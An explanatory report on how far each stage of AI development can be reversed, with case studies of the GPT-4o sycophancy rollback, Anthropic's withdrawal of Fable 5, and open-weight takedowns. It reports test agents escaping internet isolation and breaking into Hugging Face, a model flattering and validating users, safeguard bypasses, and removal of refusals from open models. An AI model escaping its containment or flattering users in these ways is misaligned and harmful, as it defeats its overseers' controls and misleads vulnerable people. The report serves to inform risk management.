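# Which stages of AI development can be undone, and which cannot

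## The stages of AI development and what it means to undo one

Some stages of AI development are far easier to undo than others. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot retrieve a published model from the people who saved a copy. Training, testing and use inside the company fall somewhere between, because the developer can stop the work and delete the results as long as nobody has stolen the model and it has done no damage in the meantime. How much care a stage deserves in advance depends partly on how easily the developer can undo it.

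For a developer, keeping control of a model usually means keeping control of a set of numbers called weights. Today's models are neural networks, which are webs of simple calculating units, and each weight sets the strength of one connection between units. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. The result is a very large file. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run, modify and copy the model, and the copy works as well as the original.

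### The stages and who holds the weights

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes development as a sequence of steps that overlap in practice. After collecting and cleaning the data, the developer pretrains the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. During pretraining, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that it can return to an earlier one if the run goes wrong. Some developers rent their machines, so the weights may be stored in another company's data centre from the start.

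Post-training turns the base model into something useful. One method is fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen material, such as a large collection of X-ray images. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards the results the developer wants and penalises the rest. The reward can come from human judgments or from an automatic check on whether a sum is right or a program runs. When the tasks involve using a computer, the model is already taking actions during training, though only in a practice environment.

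Developers alternate between training and testing a model until they are satisfied with the results, and they test for dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. The weights normally stay where they are, even when outside evaluators take part, because evaluators can query the model through an interface without having a copy of them.

The next stage is internal use, when the company's own staff use the model for research, coding or further testing, before any public release or without one. Bengio and colleagues count this as a form of deployment and note that outsiders can see little of it. California's law on frontier models, listed in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deployment more narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. The law covers internal use separately, requiring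 large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risks that such use creates.

In hosted deployment, the public can use the model but does not get its weights. People use it through an app or connect their own software to it, and some developers let customers fine-tune a version without giving them the weights. Because every request passes through servers the developer controls, the developer can restore an earlier version, which is called a rollback. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update to GPT-4o.

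Open-weight release means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call it one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one once others have copies. After release, the developer can no longer decide who gets access, monitor what they do with the model, or roll it back. Many models never reach this stage, and some never leave the company.

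Weight theft, the copying of weights by someone the developer has not authorised, is not a stage of development because it can happen at any time from the first checkpoint onwards. The thief may be an insider or even the model itself. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary code for the most advanced models, defines exfiltration broadly enough to include a model transferring its own weights out of secure storage. Companies that sign the code undertake to guard the weights until they have either published or securely deleted them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that training is much less reversible than use or deployment because the weights must be guarded for so long.

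### Four questions in one word

Calling a stage of AI development reversible can mean at least four things: that someone can stop the activity, recover or destroy every copy of the weights, deny the capability to those who gained it, or repair the harm already done.

Stopping is the simplest of these and means ending the training run or switching off the server. Recovering copies is a different task. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* draws this distinction between withdrawal, which keeps an AI system from reaching the market, and recall, which gets back or disables a system that customers already have. The definition of recall covers any measure with that aim, so a company could carry out a recall and still miss some copies. To undo a release, a recall would have to reach every copy.

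A model's capabilities can remain available after every copy of it is gone. A user may have saved the model's answers, or used them to train another model, a technique known as distillation. The user may also have access to another model that does the job about as well, in which case taking the first one away achieves little. The European Commission's chapter accounts for this by exempting from the security commitment any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

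Repair concerns the world outside the model: stolen data, lost money, injured people. It usually depends on somebody other than the developer.

An incident in July 2026 shows why stopping an AI system can be easier than undoing its effects. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, one of them an unreleased research model, in an isolated environment with certain safeguards off. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the models were running as agents, meaning they pursued a goal using software tools with little supervision. They got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI could stop the models because it was running the test. A test does not in itself give anyone a copy of the weights, so an intrusion of this kind need not leave copies to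 track down. Denying the agents the access they had gained was less simple. They had used other organisations' publicly exposed login credentials, which generally work for anyone who finds them until their owners change them. Shutting down an agent also does not repair the systems it has already entered, and the victim still has to find out what the intruder reached.

### Degrees of reversal

Few of these questions have a clean yes or no. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, work on a smaller scale, with single actions of AI agents such as editing a file or sending a message, but their grading carries over. They use five classes:

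- no effect: nothing outside changes;
- restorable: the earlier state comes back exactly;
- compensable: a further action reaches an acceptable equivalent, at a cost one can know and limit;
- hard to recover: recovery takes a human, an outside process or an open-ended effort;
- irreversible: nobody can recall the consequence or make up for it.

Deliberate disclosure to outsiders always falls in the last class. Deleting a message does not make its readers forget it.

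Under one account, exact restoration has three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever wants it back must be able to restore it without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. These conditions explain much of the difference between the stages. A training run with good checkpoints and secure storage can meet all three. Hosted deployment meets the first two if the developer has kept the old version and runs the servers itself, but it fails the third as soon as a user has acted on an answer. Open-weight release fails the second as well, because although the developer still has a perfect record of the earlier state, thousands of strangers would have to cooperate to restore it.

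Restoring an earlier state exactly can destroy work done since then. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed it again, and the researchers then restored the saved original. This erased the second writer's work in all eight trials of this kind. A more careful procedure, which removed only the agent's edit, kept the later work when the two changes were in different paragraphs and made no change when they were on the same line. A developer that rolls back a model after several months has a similar problem, because customers have by then built things on the newer version. Reversal therefore becomes more disruptive over time, even where the technical step stays as easy as on the first day.

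The grading also takes judgment. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with AI assistance. The new rating matched the draft in only 75 cases and was higher, meaning closer to irreversible, in 67. Part of the disagreement was over who might have observed a change and who could carry out the recovery, and many of the entries below depend on those two questions. Sufi is a single reviewer and a co-author, so the review is weak evidence of how often people would disagree. The entries are provisional and, except in the last row, assume that no theft has taken place.

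| Stage or event | Who holds the weights | Stop the activity? | Recover or destroy every copy? | Deny the capability? | Repair the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Developer, sometimes on rented machines | Yes | Yes, if the developer has tracked every checkpoint | Yes, apart from what the staff have learned | Seldom any to repair |
| Post-training | As above | Yes, by returning to a checkpoint | As above | As above | Seldom any, unless the model acts outside its practice environment |
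| Testing | As above | Yes | As above | Mostly | Depends on what the model reached |
| Internal use | As above | Yes, at the cost of interrupted work | As above | Partly: code and findings remain | Depends on what staff and model did |
| Hosted deployment | Developer or its hosting partner | Yes | As above | Partly: users keep outputs | Case by case |
| Open-weight release | Anyone | Only the developer's own distribution | No | No, for those who have a copy | Case by case, often with no trace of who did it |
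| Weight theft | Developer and thief | The break-in, perhaps; the thief's use, hardly | Only by reaching the thief before the copy spreads | Hardly | Case by case |

Stopping and recovering copies both fail once the weights leave the developer. The last two columns do not follow this pattern, because a model can cause lasting harm even if its weights never leave the developer.

### Irreversible, severe and fast

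An irreversible step may do little harm. Publishing the weights of a weak model is as irreversible as publishing those of a dangerous one, but it probably hurts nobody. Some very large losses, on the other hand, can be mostly repaired with money. California's legislature set the threshold for catastrophic risk by size, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident. An owner with good insurance can rebuild much of the property. The deaths are both severe and irreversible, which may be why people easily confuse severity with irreversibility.

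Speed is a third property, separate from whether a change can be undone. An agent can delete a database in a second, but staff with a recent backup may have it running again within hours. A society that slowly forgets how to do without a technology can, over many years, become unable to go back. The European Commission's chapter lists the two separately among the traits that can contribute to a systemic risk. One entry is high velocity, where harm may outrun the response, and another is changes that are permanent or take extraordinary effort, resources or time to remedy.

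### Exposure time

Speed matters to reversal because undoing something takes time, and the harm goes on meanwhile. Exposure time is the time from the start of a failure until its reversal is complete, and it has three parts:

exposure time = detection + decision + execution

Suppose a faulty update reaches users on Monday morning. The developer's staff notice on Wednesday morning, managers decide on Thursday morning to withdraw it, and by Friday morning everyone has the old version back. The rollback took one day from decision to completion, but users had the fault for four days, and nobody at the company knew about it for the first two. If the fault is in published weights, the developer can never finish withdrawing it, because some copies will always be out of reach.

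The time it takes to detect a failure is easy to overlook. California's developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but both periods start at discovery, no matter how long the failure has already lasted. Keeping the model in-house does not guarantee a short exposure either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the Hugging Face break-in as a hack that went on for several days, and the agents involved came from a developer's own test.

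Advance planning helps most with the decision step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of what developers have promised to do about dangerous models, quotes one framework that lists escalating responses: reduce access, roll back to a previous version, discontinue the model, and, as a last resort, remove it from the market or delete it. The review criticizes the developer for not saying precisely what would trigger a pause or a removal. Without such a trigger, managers have to argue about whether to act while the failure continues. The same framework also aims to slow the onset of a hazard, which doesn't change the exposure time but reduces the harm that builds up before the reversal is complete.

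## Withdrawing a model that runs on the developer's servers

A developer that hosts its own model can replace it without users having to do anything. It loads the saved checkpoint of the previous version onto its servers and sends requests there instead of to the new version. A user may get an answer from the new version in the morning and from the old one that afternoon, in the same app.

On a large service the switch can take a day, because the developer has to move the traffic without overloading the machines or breaking the software around the model. Some measures are faster. The developer can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, but the model keeps most of its habits because its weights stay the same. The developer can also filter out certain requests before they reach the model, or shut the model down without replacing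 it.

Having the old checkpoint is not enough. Whether a rollback happens in time, and whether it helps, depends on four other conditions:

- a signal that something is wrong;
- someone with the authority to act on it;
- an acceptable earlier version, which lacks the fault and still does what users need;
- users who can do without the new version.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. OpenAI had released it in May 2024 and had since updated its behaviour several times, each time with a new round of post-training. The reward signals in that training include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

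For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and gave it fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. People sometimes reward sycophantic answers with a thumbs-up. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

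Before release, the new version scored well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which grade a model's replies to fixed sets of messages. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they reacted favourably. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the A/B test had liked it.

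Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, describe a more specific warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the winner of the A/B test was a candidate known inside the company as HH, whose users were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user, and staff opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, management gave good metrics more weight than an unfavourable impression from experienced staff.

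The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday 25 April. Complaints started right away. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt from before and after the change. In Pliny's versions, an instruction to match the user's tone and "vibe" was replaced with one to be direct and avoid flattery. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began returning everyone to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

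OpenAI then promised to change how it approves updates. Behavioural faults such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a release even when the metrics looked good. The company would also test for sycophancy before release, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, likened OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of a service outage. Nearly all the promises are aimed at finding faults earlier, which makes sense because the rollback itself had worked. OpenAI could already have had a sycophancy test, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had built one in 2022.

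### Four days, and up to two billion user-days

The update had reached everyone by Friday, and the rollback was complete on Tuesday 29 April, so the exposure time was about four days. Detecting the problem took about two of those days, deciding and preparing took up to one, and carrying out the rollback took one. The exposure time was about five days if counted from Thursday, when the first users received the update.

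The number of people exposed is harder to pin down. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the week of the rollback, gives a figure of 500 million users a week. A user-day is one person using ChatGPT on one day, so the calculation is:

user-days = weekly users × (days of use per week ÷ 7) × exposure time in days

If all 500 million weekly users had opened ChatGPT on each of the four days, the total would be 2 billion user-days. If each had opened it only once a week, the total would be about 290 million. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the default model reached hundreds of millions of people a day, which would put the total around a billion. Most of those user-days were probably harmless, since flattery does little damage when someone asks for a recipe or a translation. The new system prompt also reduced the flattery for roughly the last day and a half.

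If OpenAI had completed the rollback in 12 hours instead of 24, it would have cut exposure by only an eighth. It could have prevented all exposure beyond the A/B test by acting on the testers' unease.

### What the rollback left in place

A rollback changes only the model's later answers. The people who used ChatGPT that weekend had already read its replies, and some may have acted on them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the update as endorsing harmful statements, and OpenAI wrote that the model had fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. If someone quit a job or broke with a relative because of such encouragement, restoring the earlier version did not undo that. Users also keep any replies they saved, and can still distil a model from them.

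OpenAI went back to a release from late March, known internally as GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written publicly that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y". But GG was better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those improvements by going back further. To combine an older checkpoint's behaviour with a newer one's mathematical ability, a developer has to train again.

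Users were exposed to this wider fault for far longer than four days. GG came out in late March, and GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August, more than four months later. The company was also slow to detect the fault. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them in a way no human ever had. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

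OpenAI later scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal during post-training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on a fixed set of test messages, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. These figures may overstate GPT-5's improvement, because a model trained against a score tends to do well on similar scores. They do confirm that the GPT-4o in use months after the rollback still had plenty of sycophancy to remove. OpenAI also acknowledged that changing a system prompt affects a model's output less than post-training does.

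Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher whom Goldman quotes, had similarly said in the week of the rollback that small fixes might help, but that dealing fully with sycophancy would take more substantial changes in how companies develop and train models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that training a model not to flatter may teach it only to avoid flattery that people would notice. A developer that rolled back such a model might then have trouble telling which of its saved versions was better.

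### Evidence and allegations of harm from GPT-4o

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases show that the problem was much more serious than irritating praise. But the reporters had no comparison group, so their count cannot show how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway.

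Research has so far given only partial answers about cause. In late 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have worsened these outcomes, or people already in difficulty may have used ChatGPT more. OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations from after GPT-5's release and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. The figure does not show how many would have had the same signs without a chatbot.

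The evidence that the replacement was safer is better. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in October 2025 and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI also found a significant improvement in simulated crises. These comparisons support the view that GPT-4o handled vulnerable people worse than it could have, but do not establish that it caused any particular death.

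Families have asked the courts to decide that. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was sixteen, sued OpenAI over his death. They allege that ChatGPT advised their son on methods of suicide and offered to help him draft a note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, but that acknowledgment did not address the cause of his death. Seven more suits followed in November. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs claim OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. In December another suit alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged Stein-Erik Soelberg, who was already mentally unstable, to kill his mother and then himself.

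The court decisions in these cases have dealt with procedure. In February 2026, a California judge ordered the state's courts to handle a group of the suits together (Murphy, 2026, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the number at twelve. Tech Justice Law, an organisation on the plaintiffs' side, describes the suits in its *Case Update* as arising from GPT-4o. The court found that the suits raise common questions and left those questions to be decided later.

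Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused in April to dismiss or pause a separate suit over the Soelberg deaths. According to a passage of the ruling in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, it is still undecided whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused either death. Carroll (2026) reported a new claim in July 2026 in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, and Tech Justice Law announced three more against OpenAI in October.

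Most of what the plaintiffs complain of happened outside the four days when the April update was live. Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, before OpenAI released HH, and the November suits object to the release of GPT-4o itself in May 2024. If their claims are right, even an instant rollback in April would have prevented little of the harm. To prevent more, OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4o altogether.

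### Users who will not let go

The April rollback was easier because users had had the new version for only four days and the most vocal of them disliked it. GPT-4o had been available for 15 months when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and said it would shut GPT-4o down. Users protested, and within days Altman announced that paying subscribers could keep it. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some users had said they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

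OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of its second attempt, announcing on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. By then it had given the newer models adjustable personalities, and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimates that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. With the hundreds of millions that Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention, it would be several times as many.

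Protesters in the #keep4o movement called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust" and complained of too little notice (*#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE*, 2026). During Altman's appearance on a podcast, the host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in. OpenAI did not reverse its decision this time, and ITPro reported that conversations moved automatically to GPT-5.2 after the cut-off.

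Even this withdrawal was incomplete. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the models removed from its consumer app, including GPT-4o, stayed available through its API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model. According to VentureBeat, one variant tuned for chat was due to leave the API in February 2026 as well, but others, including the full GPT-4o, would stay. Quiroz-Gutierrez found users who were setting up their own versions of the chatbot through the API. Because the weights had never left OpenAI, the company could still end API access, but doing so would also cut off the businesses that had built products on the model.

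Some users had built their work routines around GPT-4o and needed time to rebuild them on something else, which advance notice helps with. Others had grown attached to the model and stood to lose what some of them regarded as a companion. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, expected some of these users to grieve as they would for a friend. She also thought that a friendly chatbot could help some socially isolated people practise their social skills. On that view, the protest was evidence of a real benefit, and bringing the model back in August was a reasonable response.

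But users probably became attached to GPT-4o partly because it agreed with them so readily, which was the fault OpenAI was trying to remove. The people least willing to give the model up may therefore include some of those it was harming, though nobody has measured how many. The August compromise at least reduced the number of people exposed, because new and non-paying users got GPT-5 and anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to choose it. But it also kept GPT-4o available for six more months, even though the model had been nearly three times as sycophantic as its successor in OpenAI's own tests.

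OpenAI had its own reasons to hesitate before withdrawing the model. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. A developer in that position loses money by withdrawing a popular model, and the managers who would have to order the withdrawal are often responsible for growth. Cancelling a model before release avoids this problem because nobody outside the company relies on it yet.

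### A withdrawal on government orders

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two versions of its newest model after an order from the US government. It had released both on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted organisations that defend computer systems. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter barring all foreign nationals from using either model. The same day, it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

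The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off Americans too. A developer can cut off access to a hosted model quickly, but it can target particular users only as precisely as it can identify them.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and of little value to attackers. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit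 code. If that is right, the withdrawal denied attackers almost nothing, because they could have used other models. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, though it adds that government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Access came back in stages. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that on 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a group of approved US organisations, while Fable 5 stayed off. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Customers using it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect those. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) confirms the dates.

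Anthropic had protested against "recalling" a model used by hundreds of millions of people, but there were no copies to collect, so the government could fully reverse its decision. The withdrawal was also easier on users than that of GPT-4o, because they had used Fable 5 for just three days and Anthropic's previous leading model, Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. A regulator that is unsure whether a hosted model is dangerous can therefore switch it off, investigate, and switch it back on. If the alarm was false, users lose a few weeks of service.

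Losing a few weeks of service can still be expensive, especially if the threshold for acting is low. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such tricks, so applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who called the order "cartoonish", and reports concern that investors would come to doubt American AI companies. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release widely. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

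Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests, which Anthropic had trained in collaboration with the government. The classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests than before, mostly during routine coding and debugging.

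## Publishing model weights

The US government could switch Fable 5 off and on again because every copy was on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Once other people have downloaded a model's published weights, its developer can no longer switch off every copy.

Weights are easy to copy and hard to track. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the size of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as 2.8 trillion parameters (here the same as weights). In a common compressed format that uses half a byte per weight, they would take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on one external hard drive. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could download them in a little over three hours. Training is far more expensive, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost for a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

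A copy also works offline, so its owner never has to contact the developer. The developer doesn't know who has copies and cannot switch them off. Theft puts copies beyond the developer's control too, but publication makes them available to everyone at once, including people who could never have stolen them.

### Controls that depend on the server

When people run a model on their own machines, the developer loses four controls that it has over a hosted one:

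- monitoring: it cannot see what people ask, spot patterns of abuse or trace a harmful use to a person;
- account bans: there are no accounts to close, and no point at which to check who a user is;
- updated safeguards: it can publish a correction, but each holder of a copy decides whether to install it;
- withdrawal: it can end its own distribution and nothing else.

Some developers publish filters with the weights to catch dangerous requests and answers. These help people who want a safe product and did not plan to build their own filter, but anyone else can leave them switched off.

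The loss of updates affects well-meaning users too. A company that builds a product on a published model inherits the model's flaws, and may put off installing a new version because it might break the product. Tse and colleagues point out that when many products are built on a few published models, the same flaw can make them all fail at once. People who want to misuse a model have even less reason to install a version with better safeguards.

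*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares the faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published that August. OpenAI returned every ChatGPT user to the previous GPT-4o within days. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote the paper, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone. If OpenAI found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, it could publish a better version and ask people to switch.

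The developer can keep some legal control by attaching a licence that forbids certain uses, but a licence is hard to enforce against users the developer cannot observe. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibits. Tse and colleagues note that people who modify a model and upload the result do not reliably carry over the original restrictions.

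### What a takedown achieves

In April 2024, a team of Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 and removed it about a day later, saying they had missed a toxicity test that Microsoft required before release. By then other people had saved the weights, and some of them uploaded their copies publicly, so the model remained easy to find.

Microsoft's team corrected its mistake faster than OpenAI did with GPT-4o a year later. But OpenAI's rollback changed the model for every user, while Microsoft's takedown removed the model only from Microsoft's own pages. Toxicity tests check for abusive or offensive output, so the failed recall probably did little harm. A developer that discovered a serious weapons capability a day after publication would have had no better way to recall the model.

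Takedowns still have some effect. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing a model from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although a motivated person can find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* adds that stopping downloads slows the spread, and that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. A replacement may work well for people who just want a good model, but it does not deter someone who wants the old one because of its fault.

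How far a release can be undone probably also depends on the model's size. Few people own machines that can run a model like Kimi K3, so most of its users depend on a company that hosts it, and that company can stop offering it. Organisations with their own data centres don't need a host, and they include some of the most dangerous potential users. A small model can run on a laptop, so its users don't need a host either.

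Casper and colleagues describe how hosting sites with enormous numbers of models also struggle to find the rule-breaking ones they want to remove, especially as people keep uploading altered versions under new names. Researchers are developing watermarks for weights and statistical tests that show whether one model descends from another. These could help a site recognise a banned model after someone has modified it, but the site still could not remove copies from private machines.

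### Copies without safeguards

Many of the copies in circulation differ from what the developer published. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a copy of the weights can change them to remove those refusals. Doing so has become cheap and quick, and takes little expertise. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one.

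The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) carries a May 2026 Financial Times investigation into how common such altered models are. The maker of one program for removing safeguards said that people had used it to create more than 3,500 modified models and had downloaded these models 13 million times. The Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested some altered models and got answers to questions about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

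Both counts come from the program's maker and cover only that program. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people use the models, since one person or automated system can download a model many times. They are a poor measure of harm too, since some users only want a model that refuses fewer innocent requests. Still, the figures show that the altered models are widely circulated. An ordinary user does not have to alter a model, because somebody else has already done it and uploaded the result.

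The maker also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. OpenAI took about two days to conclude that its GPT-4o update was faulty. If a developer took that long to notice a problem in published weights, altered copies would already be in circulation.

Google told the reporters that all open models face this problem and that it rigorously tests its own before launch. A person close to Meta said the company does not release a model it judges to pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Both companies thus rely on decisions they make before publication.

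Safeguards can also disappear by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which people fine-tuned models for harmless purposes and weakened their safety training without noticing. Standard tests often missed the change.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If anyone can remove a refusal, a more durable protection would be to train a model without the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They trained one model on unfiltered data and, for the others, removed documents on subjects related to biological weapons.

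The filter first flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". In the strict version, the researchers discarded all flagged documents, 8 to 10 per cent of the total. In the milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents intended for the last phase of training and put back those that looked harmless, which reduced the share discarded in that phase to about 5 per cent. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

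The researchers tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless knowledge. The original questions were too easy to guess, since always picking the longest of the four answers gave 46 per cent correct, compared with 25 per cent by chance. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

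The researchers then tried to teach the finished models the missing material by training them for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles was enough to break one of the best of those later safeguards, but it did not change what the filtered models knew about the dangerous subjects.

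A filtered model could still make good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers supplied one, so a model with a search tool might look up what it never learned. Adding one of the later safeguards made this harder, but every combination of defences failed when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that where dangerous information is easy to find, a person could search for it without the model's help. This weakness therefore matters less for simple facts, but perhaps more for a plan that someone has to assemble from many papers.

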